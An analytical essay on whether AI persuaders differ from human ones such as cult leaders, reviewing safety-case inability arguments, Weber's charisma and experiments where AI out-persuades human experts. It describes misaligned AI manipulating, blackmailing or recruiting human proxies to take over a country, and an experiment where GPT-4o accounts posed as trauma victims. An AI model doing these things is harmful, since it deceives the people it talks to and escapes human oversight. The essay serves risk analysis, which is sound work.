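# Physical Presence, Group Ritual, Coercion and Known Machine Identity: How AI Persuaders Differ from Human Ones

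## What an AI persuader lacks and why the difference matters

An AI persuader is an AI system that changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. Chatbots already do this in small ways, and researchers who study the risks of advanced AI want to know how far it could go. One way to estimate this is to study people who did great harm mainly by influencing others, such as cult leaders, demagogues and dictators rising to power. But those people could be physically present with their followers, and an AI system usually cannot. There is disagreement over whether this difference makes the human cases a poor guide.

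Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, the founders of the American religious group Heaven's Gate, recruited several hundred followers at public meetings in the mid-1970s. In 1976 a core of a few dozen stopped recruiting and took up a monastic life together. In 1997, Applewhite and 38 others killed themselves. Someone talking to ChatGPT alone on a phone can close the app at any moment and knows that it is software. Yet when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT prone to flattery, large numbers of users demanded it back, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Demanding a product back is far less extreme than dying for a leader. People disagree about how much of that difference comes from the lack of in-person meetings and how much from the fact that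 nobody built GPT-4o to recruit anyone.

### The inability argument, and persuasion as a way round it

A common reason for not worrying about an AI system is that it lacks the abilities it would need to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument and illustrates it with a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, nobody needs to guard the diamond. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds, which the paper calls a control argument. An inability argument holds only if the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions.

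To make the case, a team of testers first lists the strategies by which the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies, and trains the system on those tasks to check that any failure reflects a real inability and not just poor prompting. Finally, the developer has to argue that nobody else will think of a strategy the testers missed. Clymer and colleagues consider such arguments potentially strong if the system falls short by a wide margin, but expect them to stop working as systems become more capable.

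AI companies still use this kind of reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case about misaligned models with the claim that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

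*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum essay, argues against a cruder, everyday version of this view, which holds that there is little to fear from a misaligned AI as long as it has no body to do harm with. The usual reply is that such an AI could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. In the diamond story, it would be an infant who can talk the guard into handing over the diamond. Persuasion therefore matters here as a substitute for abilities the system lacks, as well as a risk in its own right.

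Defenders of the inability argument might grant that an AI able to persuade people could get them to act physically on its behalf, but object that humans who persuaded on that scale had a physical presence, a congregation and sometimes a gang, all of which the AI lacks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests where the system tries to manipulate people and fails, from indirect ones, which rest on the absence of a skill that manipulation supposedly needs. It rates indirect arguments as weaker in general, because they assume that the list of needed skills covers every way of succeeding, and because strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The objection that an AI has no body is an indirect argument, and the paper's own provisional list of needed skills (awareness of its situation,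 strategic planning, and the ability to model other minds) includes nothing physical.

### Why human persuaders serve as the reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely or how severe a new case will be. Humans are the obvious reference class for large-scale harm by influence, since nothing else has much of a record. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses this class to answer a friend's doubt that an AI could gain power through persuasion. It cites powerful historical figures and argues that if one of them could do it, so could a superintelligence. In the essay's scenario, the AI would choose several human proxies and help them take over a country.

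Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, makes a more careful version of the inference, arguing that the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time with a target and plenty of information about that person, set a lower bound on what is possible. Barnes suggests measuring it by how well the best politicians do at in-person canvassing, by how far spouses change each other's views, or by "AI box" experiments, role-playing games in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Canvassers and spouses are physically present, while the AI box player usually has only text. If much of the canvassers' and spouses' influence comes from being there in person, a lower bound based on their results doesn't carry over to a chatbot.

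A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises one between human and AI persuaders, observing that persuasion is often more than words. Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers, and the same sentence affects people differently when it comes from a big, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Another commenter answers that AI systems can already produce images, video and sound, and could also recruit a charismatic person to help them.

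Lenin and Bonaparte are on the list of human examples because they won, which is a separate problem from their having bodies. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, so the list shows that success is possible but is poor evidence of how often it happens. The essay replies that an AI could back many proxies at once and drop the failures. That may be right, but the historical cases can't settle it because it is a claim about AI.

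### Four ingredients, and one fact about the audience

Physical presence means being in the same place as the person one is trying to influence. Group ritual means activities that followers repeatedly do together, such as singing, confessing or sharing meals. Physical coercion means using or threatening force against someone's body. Human credibility means the standing a speaker has as a person with something to lose and a history that others can check.

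Researchers draw the boundary of coercion in different places. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs, and coercion falls outside persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes nearly the same distinctions and describes coercion as the forced restriction of someone's choices. Dassanayake and colleagues, however, count threats and blackmail as a type of manipulation.

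Under any of these definitions, a chatbot can't lock a door, but it can threaten to publish a secret. It lacks only *physical* coercion, so the claim that AI "cannot coerce" is too broad.

None of these definitions requires deciding whether an AI system has intentions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because a system can change a user's beliefs without its designers wanting it to.

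The audience's knowledge that it faces a machine differs from the other four ingredients, which concern what the speaker has or does. This one concerns what the listener knows, and it can vary independently of the others. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, a system from Meta that negotiated in private messages with human players of the board game Diplomacy. Cicero had no body, but it placed first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of the players was an AI. They also recount the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who knew that LaMDA was the company's own language model and still came to believe, through talking with it, that it was sentient. His case is a single anecdote, but it shows that knowing a speaker is a machine does not always protect people from being persuaded by it.

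Another reason to treat the audience's knowledge that it is dealing with a machine separately is that this knowledge depends on the setting or on disclosure, and a dishonest operator can skip the disclosure. A system's lack of a body, by contrast, holds wherever it runs, unless someone gives it one. In the diamond story, a safety argument that depends on disclosure is therefore comparable to the jail rather than the infant.

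### Three tests for each ingredient

Successful leaders nearly always held gatherings, but that doesn't show that gatherings are necessary. To learn whether an ingredient matters, one has to compare how often people succeed with it and without it. Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be leaders, 950 hold gatherings and 50 only write, and that 19 of the 950 and 1 of the 50 succeed. Then 95% of the successful leaders held gatherings, but the success rate is 2% in both groups, so gatherings made no difference in this invented population. The same comparison can't be made directly for having a body, because every human persuader has had one, whether they succeeded or failed.

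*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* mentions crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. A crime boss can usually turn up in person, but the example shows that an established leader can do without physical presence while keeping the means of force. It doesn't show that a stranger could start out without being present, because the bosses had built up loyalty and fear before their arrest and still had men outside who could hurt people.

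Each ingredient needs three tests: whether it was present in the human cases, whether removing it weakens influence and by how much, and whether something else can supply it. The exact questions depend on the ingredient.

| Ingredient | Was it there? | Does removing it weaken influence? | Can something else supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Did followers meet the leader, or know the leader from print and radio? | Make the same request in person and remotely | A robot body, a voice, a human helper |
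| Group ritual | Did devotion come before the gatherings or out of them? | Compare members who took part with members who stayed away | Online groups, or meetings that users organise themselves |
| Physical coercion | Who obeyed within reach of force, and who joined freely? | See whether obedience lasts once the threat has gone | Blackmail, control of money or accounts, human enforcers |
| Human credibility | Did followers point to what the leader had given up? | Attribute one message to speakers with and without a stake in it | A record of good advice, or a trusted person who vouches for the system |

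The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. If removing an ingredient such as physical presence cut a persuader's success with each listener by nine-tenths, that would be an enormous effect in an experiment. But a system with hundreds of millions of users may still gain more followers than any cult has had, which matters when the harm depends on the number of followers rather than on persuading one particular person.

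Human helpers appear repeatedly in the last column, and a single devoted helper can fill all four gaps by visiting people, hosting a meeting, making a threat and lending the system a human name. The gaps are therefore not independent, and an analyst who lowers the risk estimate separately for each one may be counting the same obstacle four times. The risk then depends heavily on whether the system can win its first recruit, whom it has to persuade without any of these four advantages.

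### Compliance, attitude change and lasting commitment

"Influence" covers at least three outcomes, and an ingredient may matter for one and hardly at all for another. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs change. For example, a person may sign a petition to get rid of the canvasser. Attitude change is a shift in opinion measured before and after a message or conversation, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Lasting commitment is loyalty to a person, group or cause that persists despite the sacrifices it requires, like that of the Applewhite followers who stayed for two decades. A move from 40 to 55 on a question about tax policy is not enough evidence of lasting commitment.

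Studies often measure one outcome of persuasion and treat it as a proxy for the others. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion, in either humans or other AI models, as successful persuasion and manipulation. On that measure, six models have success rates between 82.2% and 98.8%. These rates don't measure whether anyone would act on the new opinion or still hold it a month later.

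Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour separately. Participants rated a view from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read information cards, and rated the view again. They then had a chance to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. In the health experiments, beliefs changed but there was no significant effect on behaviour. The behavioural tasks were also small and immediate, so they measure something closer to compliance than to commitment.

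Burtell and Woodside use a distinction that the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues drew in 1953. An opinion is a person's usual answer to a specific question, and an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Most studies now use "attitude change" to mean something closer to a change in what Hovland called an opinion. Burtell and Woodside think the more dangerous effects come from attitudes in Hovland's sense, since these are more closely tied to what people do. Barnes adds that some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, which probably makes them easier to change and less consequential.

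Short-lived effects can still add up. Barnes points out that a persuader needn't convert someone permanently in one sitting if the person comes to trust that source above others and returns before the effect wears off. This can happen without an in-person gathering, though it is hard to say whether the result is lasting commitment or only resembles it.

### What each mistake does to a safety argument

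Developers will underestimate the risk from an AI persuader if they give too much weight to its differences from human ones, and overestimate it if they give too little. Suppose, hypothetically, that the human record, taken at face value, implies a 1% chance of some catastrophe, and that the acceptable limit is 0.1%, the figure Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration. A developer who believes these differences remove 99% of the risk estimates it at 0.01% and deploys the system. If they remove only half, the true figure is 0.5%, which is fifty times the estimate and five times the limit. The developer may also have skipped direct tests of persuasion because they seemed unnecessary.

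A critic can also make the opposite mistake. If the absence of these ingredients really does remove 99% of the danger and the critic ignores it, the critic reports a 1% risk for a system whose true risk is 0.01%. People then lose a useful system, and attention goes to the wrong threat. Barnes warned that worries about persuasion are prone to being overblown, and guessed that the problem was perhaps ten times smaller than more standard alignment failures.

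I'd expect neither side to correct itself unprompted.

 

Developers have a motive to exaggerate how much their systems are limited by what they lack, and critics have a motive to dismiss those limits. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read a "risk case" by outside experts alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both sides.

There are three competing views on how to weigh these differences. The first is that influence on the scale of the human cases required a body, a group and a human name, so the record of those cases overstates what an AI persuader could do. The second is that words were essential and the rest was helpful or replaceable, so the record applies mostly unchanged to AI. The third is that a known machine has an advantage over any human in persuading some people, so the record could understate the danger to them.

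## The case that influence needed a body, a group and a human name

The best version of the first view combines a sociologist's account of why people follow leaders with psychological research on how people treat machines. Two essays from late 2026 add the more practical objection that AI systems persuade people well in experiments but have had little visible effect elsewhere.

### What in charisma requires a person

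The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished three reasons people accept authority. They obey a tax office because of legal rules and a hereditary chief because of custom. They obey a charismatic leader because they believe this particular person is extraordinary. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines charisma as a quality of an individual's personality that leads others to treat them as having superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers.

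Under this definition, followers have to recognise the leader as extraordinary, whether or not the leader really has such powers. They can withdraw that recognition, so a charismatic leader has to keep supplying proof. Prophets have to work wonders and warlords have to win battles. If they keep failing, or their followers see no benefit, their authority tends to disappear. One of Weber's examples is the emperor of China, who might have to do public penance, or even abdicate, after a drought or a flood.

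Scholars disagree about how far charisma depends on the individual leader. *Charisma disenchanted*, a close reading of Weber and his critics, argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, goes further and finds passages in Weber that place charisma in institutions, rituals of investiture and social roles. A magician has charisma during a drought and a warlord has it when an enemy attacks, because the role, the public's expectations and the moment fit together. But Barisione accepts that Weber thought of "pure" charisma as originally personal and described only the personal kind in his late lectures.

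Very little of this requires a body. Followers can recognise someone they have only read about, and a system that gives good medical advice provides a sort of proof every day. It's harder to see how a chatbot could be heroic, because it has nothing obvious to risk, and research on costly displays suggests followers care what a leader has risked.

The group matters too. In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's staff are disciples who live communally and depend on gifts instead of salaries. A defender of the first view can argue that such a group sustains recognition of the leader when proof is lacking. If a prophecy fails, a few dozen people who share a house can talk each other out of their doubts. A lone user whose chatbot has given terrible advice has only the chatbot to do that. According to theories of ritual, shared activities may also produce the devotion in the first place.

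### Social presence and the threshold model

Social presence is the feeling that the other party is a real social being who is there. Social presence theory holds that the stronger this feeling is, the more strongly people respond to a partner. Researchers first used the theory to compare telephone calls with meetings, and now use it to compare software with people. According to the theory, a leader's body matters because it makes the leader feel real, so a voice or a vivid letter might have some of the same effect.

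Jim Blascovich and colleagues developed the threshold model of social influence in 2002 for virtual reality, where a user may believe that a person controls a digital figure (an "avatar") or that a program does (an "agent"). *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) explains that users feel engaged in a real interaction because of both their belief that a human is behind the figure and the realism of its behaviour. Once the two together pass a threshold, the figure can influence the user socially. A figure that the user believes to be human therefore needs very little realism, while a known program needs nearly perfect realism.

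The prediction doesn't apply to reflexes, since people flinch at a virtual punch whether a person or a program throws it. The threshold for a known program also depends on how much the interaction matters to the user's goals, known in the model as self-relevance. Blascovich and Beall put chatting about the weather at the low end and falling in love at the high end. Giving up one's family and savings to follow a leader surely belongs near falling in love. If the model is right, a known machine might easily change someone's opinion of a tax but fail to persuade them to give up their family and savings for a leader.

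That is good support for the claim that followers need a human name, but it weakens the claim that they need a body. Blascovich and Beall count even the printed name "Winston Churchill" in a biography as an avatar, because readers know that it refers to a real person. Under the model, a machine can also influence people if it is realistic enough. But the model measures realism by movement, then body shape, then photographic likeness, so it makes no clear prediction about a chatbot that writes like a person but has no body.

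The evidence for the model is mixed. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, asked people to talk about themselves to a virtual listener. Some believed that a person controlled the listener, and others that a computer did. In both groups, the listener reacted to what some participants said and did nothing for the rest. Believing that a person was in control barely changed how participants rated the listener or behaved towards it, but the listener's reactions affected both. Von der Pütten and colleagues also describe a 2007 persuasion experiment by Guadagno and colleagues, in which participants felt more social presence when they believed that the figure was human. But that experiment found no interaction between belief and realism, although the model predicts that realism should matter much more for a known program.

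Pooled results are more favourable to the model. A meta-analysis of 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants, by Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss, found that believing a human controlled the virtual figure raised social presence by 0.65 standard deviations and people's evaluation of the figure by 0.30, but had no effect on behaviour. Felnhofer and colleagues interpret this to mean that deliberate responses depend on whom people think they are dealing with, while automatic ones don't. Joining a movement is deliberate, so we can infer little about it from the lack of an effect on behaviour.

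The best evidence for the first view is a broader review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025). It covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People were less generous to machines, for instance sharing less money in economic games, and felt less guilt towards them. They also rated machines as less competent and less likeable. But they took similar risks in relying on machines and disclosed about as much to them. Apparently people will rely on a machine and confide in it without feeling that they owe it much, which matters because lasting commitment is largely a willingness to give things up.

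This argument has a gap, because the games measured what people would give *to* a machine, and a persuader can ask for sacrifices on behalf of something else. Many cult leaders asked their followers to give to God or to the group. In one of the experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that the donations at stake were fractions of a pound, so the result may not generalise to larger ones.

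### Simon and Tadepalli on the gap between experiments and the world

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experimenters avoid the first difficulty by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

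Simon's essay cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot persuades a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of between a quarter and about a half would help a campaign, but it's far smaller than one might expect from a technology that produces arguments almost for free.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the November 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign propaganda. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what one would expect if the ads had worked. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an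 hour or more, which is roughly two or three of every thousand people texted.

Propagandists did no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These findings vary a lot in strength. An AI-generated ad is a human campaign's message made with a new tool, so its failure reveals little about a system that holds a conversation. Polls can be wrong for many reasons besides ads, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The texting result is more relevant, but without a reply rate for human texters, it's hard to say whether voters were avoiding machines or just ignoring political texts. I think the propaganda record is stronger evidence, since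 those operators were highly motivated and had few scruples, though the first report covers much weaker models than today's.

Tadepalli's explanation is that studies make persuasion easier. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A political canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they shut the door.

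Most of this case is about attention, and would apply equally to a human who had only a keyboard. The historical cases also differ less on this point than it seems, because the people who came to Applewhite and Nettles's public meetings had volunteered their attention, much as study participants do. Getting attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign that wants to reach strangers, but a much smaller one for an assistant that someone already opens every evening.

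The canvasser's foot in the door does depend on physical presence, because turning someone away in person takes more effort than ignoring a text. Experiments on requests and obedience can measure how much difference this makes. Trust by default depends instead on identity. A study participant can assume that a university or research institute is behind the chatbot, while a reader on social media sees an account with no history. Tadepalli doubts that anyone has changed their mind because of a "random no-name account". But a human with such an account would have the same problem, so the problem is the lack of a reputation.

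AI systems can also borrow a human identity. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. According to Linch, the accounts changed more minds than about 98% of real users did, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. They had no body or group, but they had made-up human biographies. The experiment doesn't show how much the biographies helped, and the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the accounts again didn't have to win their attention. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects and puts current AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

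### From "helped" to "was necessary"

Stated as an inability argument, the first view runs as follows:

1. The people who did great harm mainly by influence were physically among their followers, led a group, and had a human name and history.
2. These things helped them gain influence.
3. Without these things, nobody could gain influence on that scale.
4. An AI persuader lacks them and can't get adequate substitutes.
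5. Therefore an AI persuader can't gain influence on that scale.

Premise 1 is broadly true, although some leaders reached most of their followers through print or radio. The research on social presence makes premise 2 plausible. Premise 3 is the weak one, because the first two don't support it. Running shoes help marathon runners, and nearly all champions wear them, but Abebe Bikila won the 1960 Olympic marathon barefoot. Premise 4 depends on what robots, voices and human helpers can supply.

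Neither Weber nor the threshold model rules out influence by a program that people know is a program. Weber described how one kind of authority works among humans and had no reason to ask what else might produce the same obedience. Under the threshold model, a known program needs near-perfect realism, which is demanding but not impossible.

Influence may also work in ways that don't resemble charisma. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion works by truthfully showing people that something is in their interests. In Binder's account, manipulation helps but isn't necessary, and an AI system could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. This plausibly explains how an AI might recruit a business partner. I don't see how it explains the deaths at Heaven's Gate, unless the followers had first come to believe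 something very strange about their interests. So persuasion of this kind may lead to a lot of cooperation without devotion.

The view doesn't need premise 3 if it claims only that the ingredients an AI lacks made human influence much easier. An AI persuader could then still do less than human persuaders have done, but its lack of a body would not be enough to show that it is safe.

### The reply that the ingredients work only together

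Defenders of this view have a good reply to experiments that find only a small effect for a body, a group or a human name. The three may do little separately but a great deal together. A stranger at the door is easier to refuse than someone whose sacrifices are well known, asking in a room full of friends who have already said yes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a written appeal converts 1 person in 1,000. Adding a personal meeting, a group or a trusted name raises that to 2, adding any two raises it to 5, and adding all three raises it to 100. An experimenter who tests each addition separately will find that it gains one extra convert, and summing those effects predicts 4 converts for the full combination instead of 100. An experimenter who starts with the full combination and removes one element will see the number fall from 100 to 5. Researchers would have to test all eight combinations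 to find the whole pattern, but most studies of AI persuasion involve strangers talking once, with almost none of these elements present.

Barisione's reading of Weber gives the reply some historical support, because it treats charisma as a match between a social position, the public's expectations and a moment of crisis, none of which is enough alone. However, a body isn't one of these factors. The two-factor experiments on virtual figures don't support the reply, since neither von der Pütten's study nor Guadagno's found that belief in a human and realistic behaviour reinforced each other. But they are a weak test, because neither included a group or a relationship that lasted beyond the laboratory.

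It's also possible that the ingredients substitute for each other. If meeting the leader and joining a group both mainly reassure newcomers, influence would drop substantially only if both were removed. An experiment that removes one ingredient at a time wouldn't detect this either. An AI persuader could then recover most of the lost influence by regaining just one of them.

Even if the ingredients do work only together, there may be other ways of gaining influence that don't need all of them. The safety argument would also be more fragile than it looks. In the invented example, a system with two of the three ingredients wins 5 people in 1,000, which seems fairly harmless, but adding the third multiplies that by twenty. A developer who tested the chatbot alone would miss this increase if users could then introduce it to their friends and host its meetings.

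## The case that words alone are enough

The second view is that language accounted for most of the persuasion in the human cases and the other factors were unnecessary. This began as speculation, but its supporters can now point to large experiments in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders, although all the experts were limited to typing.

### Early versions of the view

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI might become dangerously persuasive well before it matched humans in general, though he expected progress to be gradual. Much of his reasoning concerned feedback. Propagandists learn slowly from a few campaigns with unclear results, while a chatbot's developer can learn from millions of conversations. His list of persuasion tools went beyond words, however. It included a "coach" that tells a human what to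 say to a target, and in one example the human also drugs the target over dinner.

Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that human persuaders are limited mainly by time. Friends and partners probably change each other's views far more than campaigns do, but no campaign can give each voter that much personal attention, whereas an AI system could. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions, and a developer could use this data for training. She guessed there was a 30% chance that a companion bot as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner would be feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. One reason she gave for doubt is that people evolved among manipulators, so they shouldn't have many weaknesses that are easy to exploit. The most persuasive system she imagined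 also relied on more than words, since it had a simulated face and could show people faked videos.

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside expected AI systems to become more persuasive as they grew more human-like and formed ongoing relationships with users. So none of these writers quite claimed that plain text would be enough, though they agreed that a persuader doesn't have to be physically present.

Psychological support for this comes from *The Media Equation* (1996), in which the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically treat computers and other media much as they treat other people, even when they know the difference. In one of Nass's experiments, participants worked with a text-only computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more kindly when it asked for the ratings itself than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did,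 much as people soften criticism to someone's face.

If a few lines of text can set off a social response, a persuader may not need a body to get one. In von der Pütten's study, a virtual listener's reactions affected people more than did their beliefs about who controlled it. Barnes makes a similar point about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the companion app Replika, both of which gave some users the impression of a real person. But Zhou and colleagues found that people are less generous to machines than to humans, so the media equation probably weakens when a social response requires more sacrifice than politeness does.

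### From parity to large effects

Researchers who first pooled experiments comparing AI with human persuaders found the two about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes how Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found no difference in how much AI and humans changed attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

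That average combines very different comparisons. Seven of the twelve used a single written message, and in five of those seven the message came from a model of the GPT-3 generation. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found that conversations did much better than single messages when they analysed format, model and topic together, but warned that they had too few data points to support such a detailed analysis. Their search ended in May 2025, so the finding of parity applies to older models.

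Later in 2025, two large projects measured how well AI could persuade people in conversation, without human opponents. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of that shift remained a month later, and that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbots moved opinion by more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker loyalties.

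*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from either conversation or tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring adds little, less than one point by any method they tried.

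They also gave the models different persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 with only a basic instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, a doorstep method built on listening without judgement and exchanging personal stories, did worse than the basic instruction. A supporter of the second view can take this as evidence that facts matter and rapport doesn't. But field experiments have found that deep canvassing works on doorsteps, so it may have done poorly in text because it needs a person to be physically present.

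### Experts against AI, with everyone typing

The 2025 projects left open whether a skilled human could have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, answered this with four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software matched participants live with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

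Some of the human persuaders were ordinary participants. Others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament or had debated at world championships. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and competed for cash prizes.

The AI systems beat every human group. In the first two experiments they moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did, and they led the debaters by 6.0 points. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI systems they faced. No individual human exceeded the AI average. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written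 at any point. Coaching reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

The fourth experiment measured donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The paper's first version, from June 2026, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence, as Clark reported in *Import AI 462*; the November revision raised it to 14.7 pence. The donors also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

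AI doesn't win every verbal contest by this much. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model competed against human experts in anonymised Oxford-style debates, winning 51.2% of them and ranking sixth of 21 debaters. Judges picked the winners of those debates, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much the person in the conversation changed their mind.

### Why the AI won

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to about 55 words per message and delayed their replies by about 92 seconds, those systems did no better than the coached debaters. They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

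The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups, human and AI. After the researchers adjusted for it, they detected no further difference between humans and AI. The accuracy of the claims mattered little, because people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

This mostly supports the second view. If opinions shift because of the amount of information, text is enough to change them, and a machine can supply more information than any human. But at the same speed and length, the AI was only about as persuasive as a well-coached debater and showed no sign of special insight into people.

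The explanation may also apply only to opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money. In their second experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Yet supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst of eight at getting signatures. Nobody yet has a good explanation of what gets people to act.

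### What a contest held in text can show

The human persuaders in these experiments, like the AI system, had in effect no physical presence. Canvassers who normally stand on a doorstep, read people's faces and make it awkward to walk away could do none of this. The other studies have the same limitation or include no human persuaders.

| Study | AI's channel | Human's channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
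| Hölbling and colleagues, 2025 | Written messages or text chat | Mostly text | No difference on average |
| *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025 | Text chat | None | AI moves candidate support by 2–3 points in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Text chat | None | AI moves opinion by 10.6 points with its best strategy |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Text chat | Text chat | AI leads experts by 4–6 points |

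The results therefore show that AI can win without a body, but not that bodies are unimportant. Suppose that a canvasser's influence in person equals the effect of the words plus a bonus for being there. In text, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and the AI by about 12.8. To catch up, a canvasser in the room would need a bonus of about 5.9 points, which would nearly double the effect. The experimental results are equally compatible with a bonus of zero, which would mean bodies don't matter for this outcome, and a bonus of ten points, which would put the canvasser comfortably ahead.

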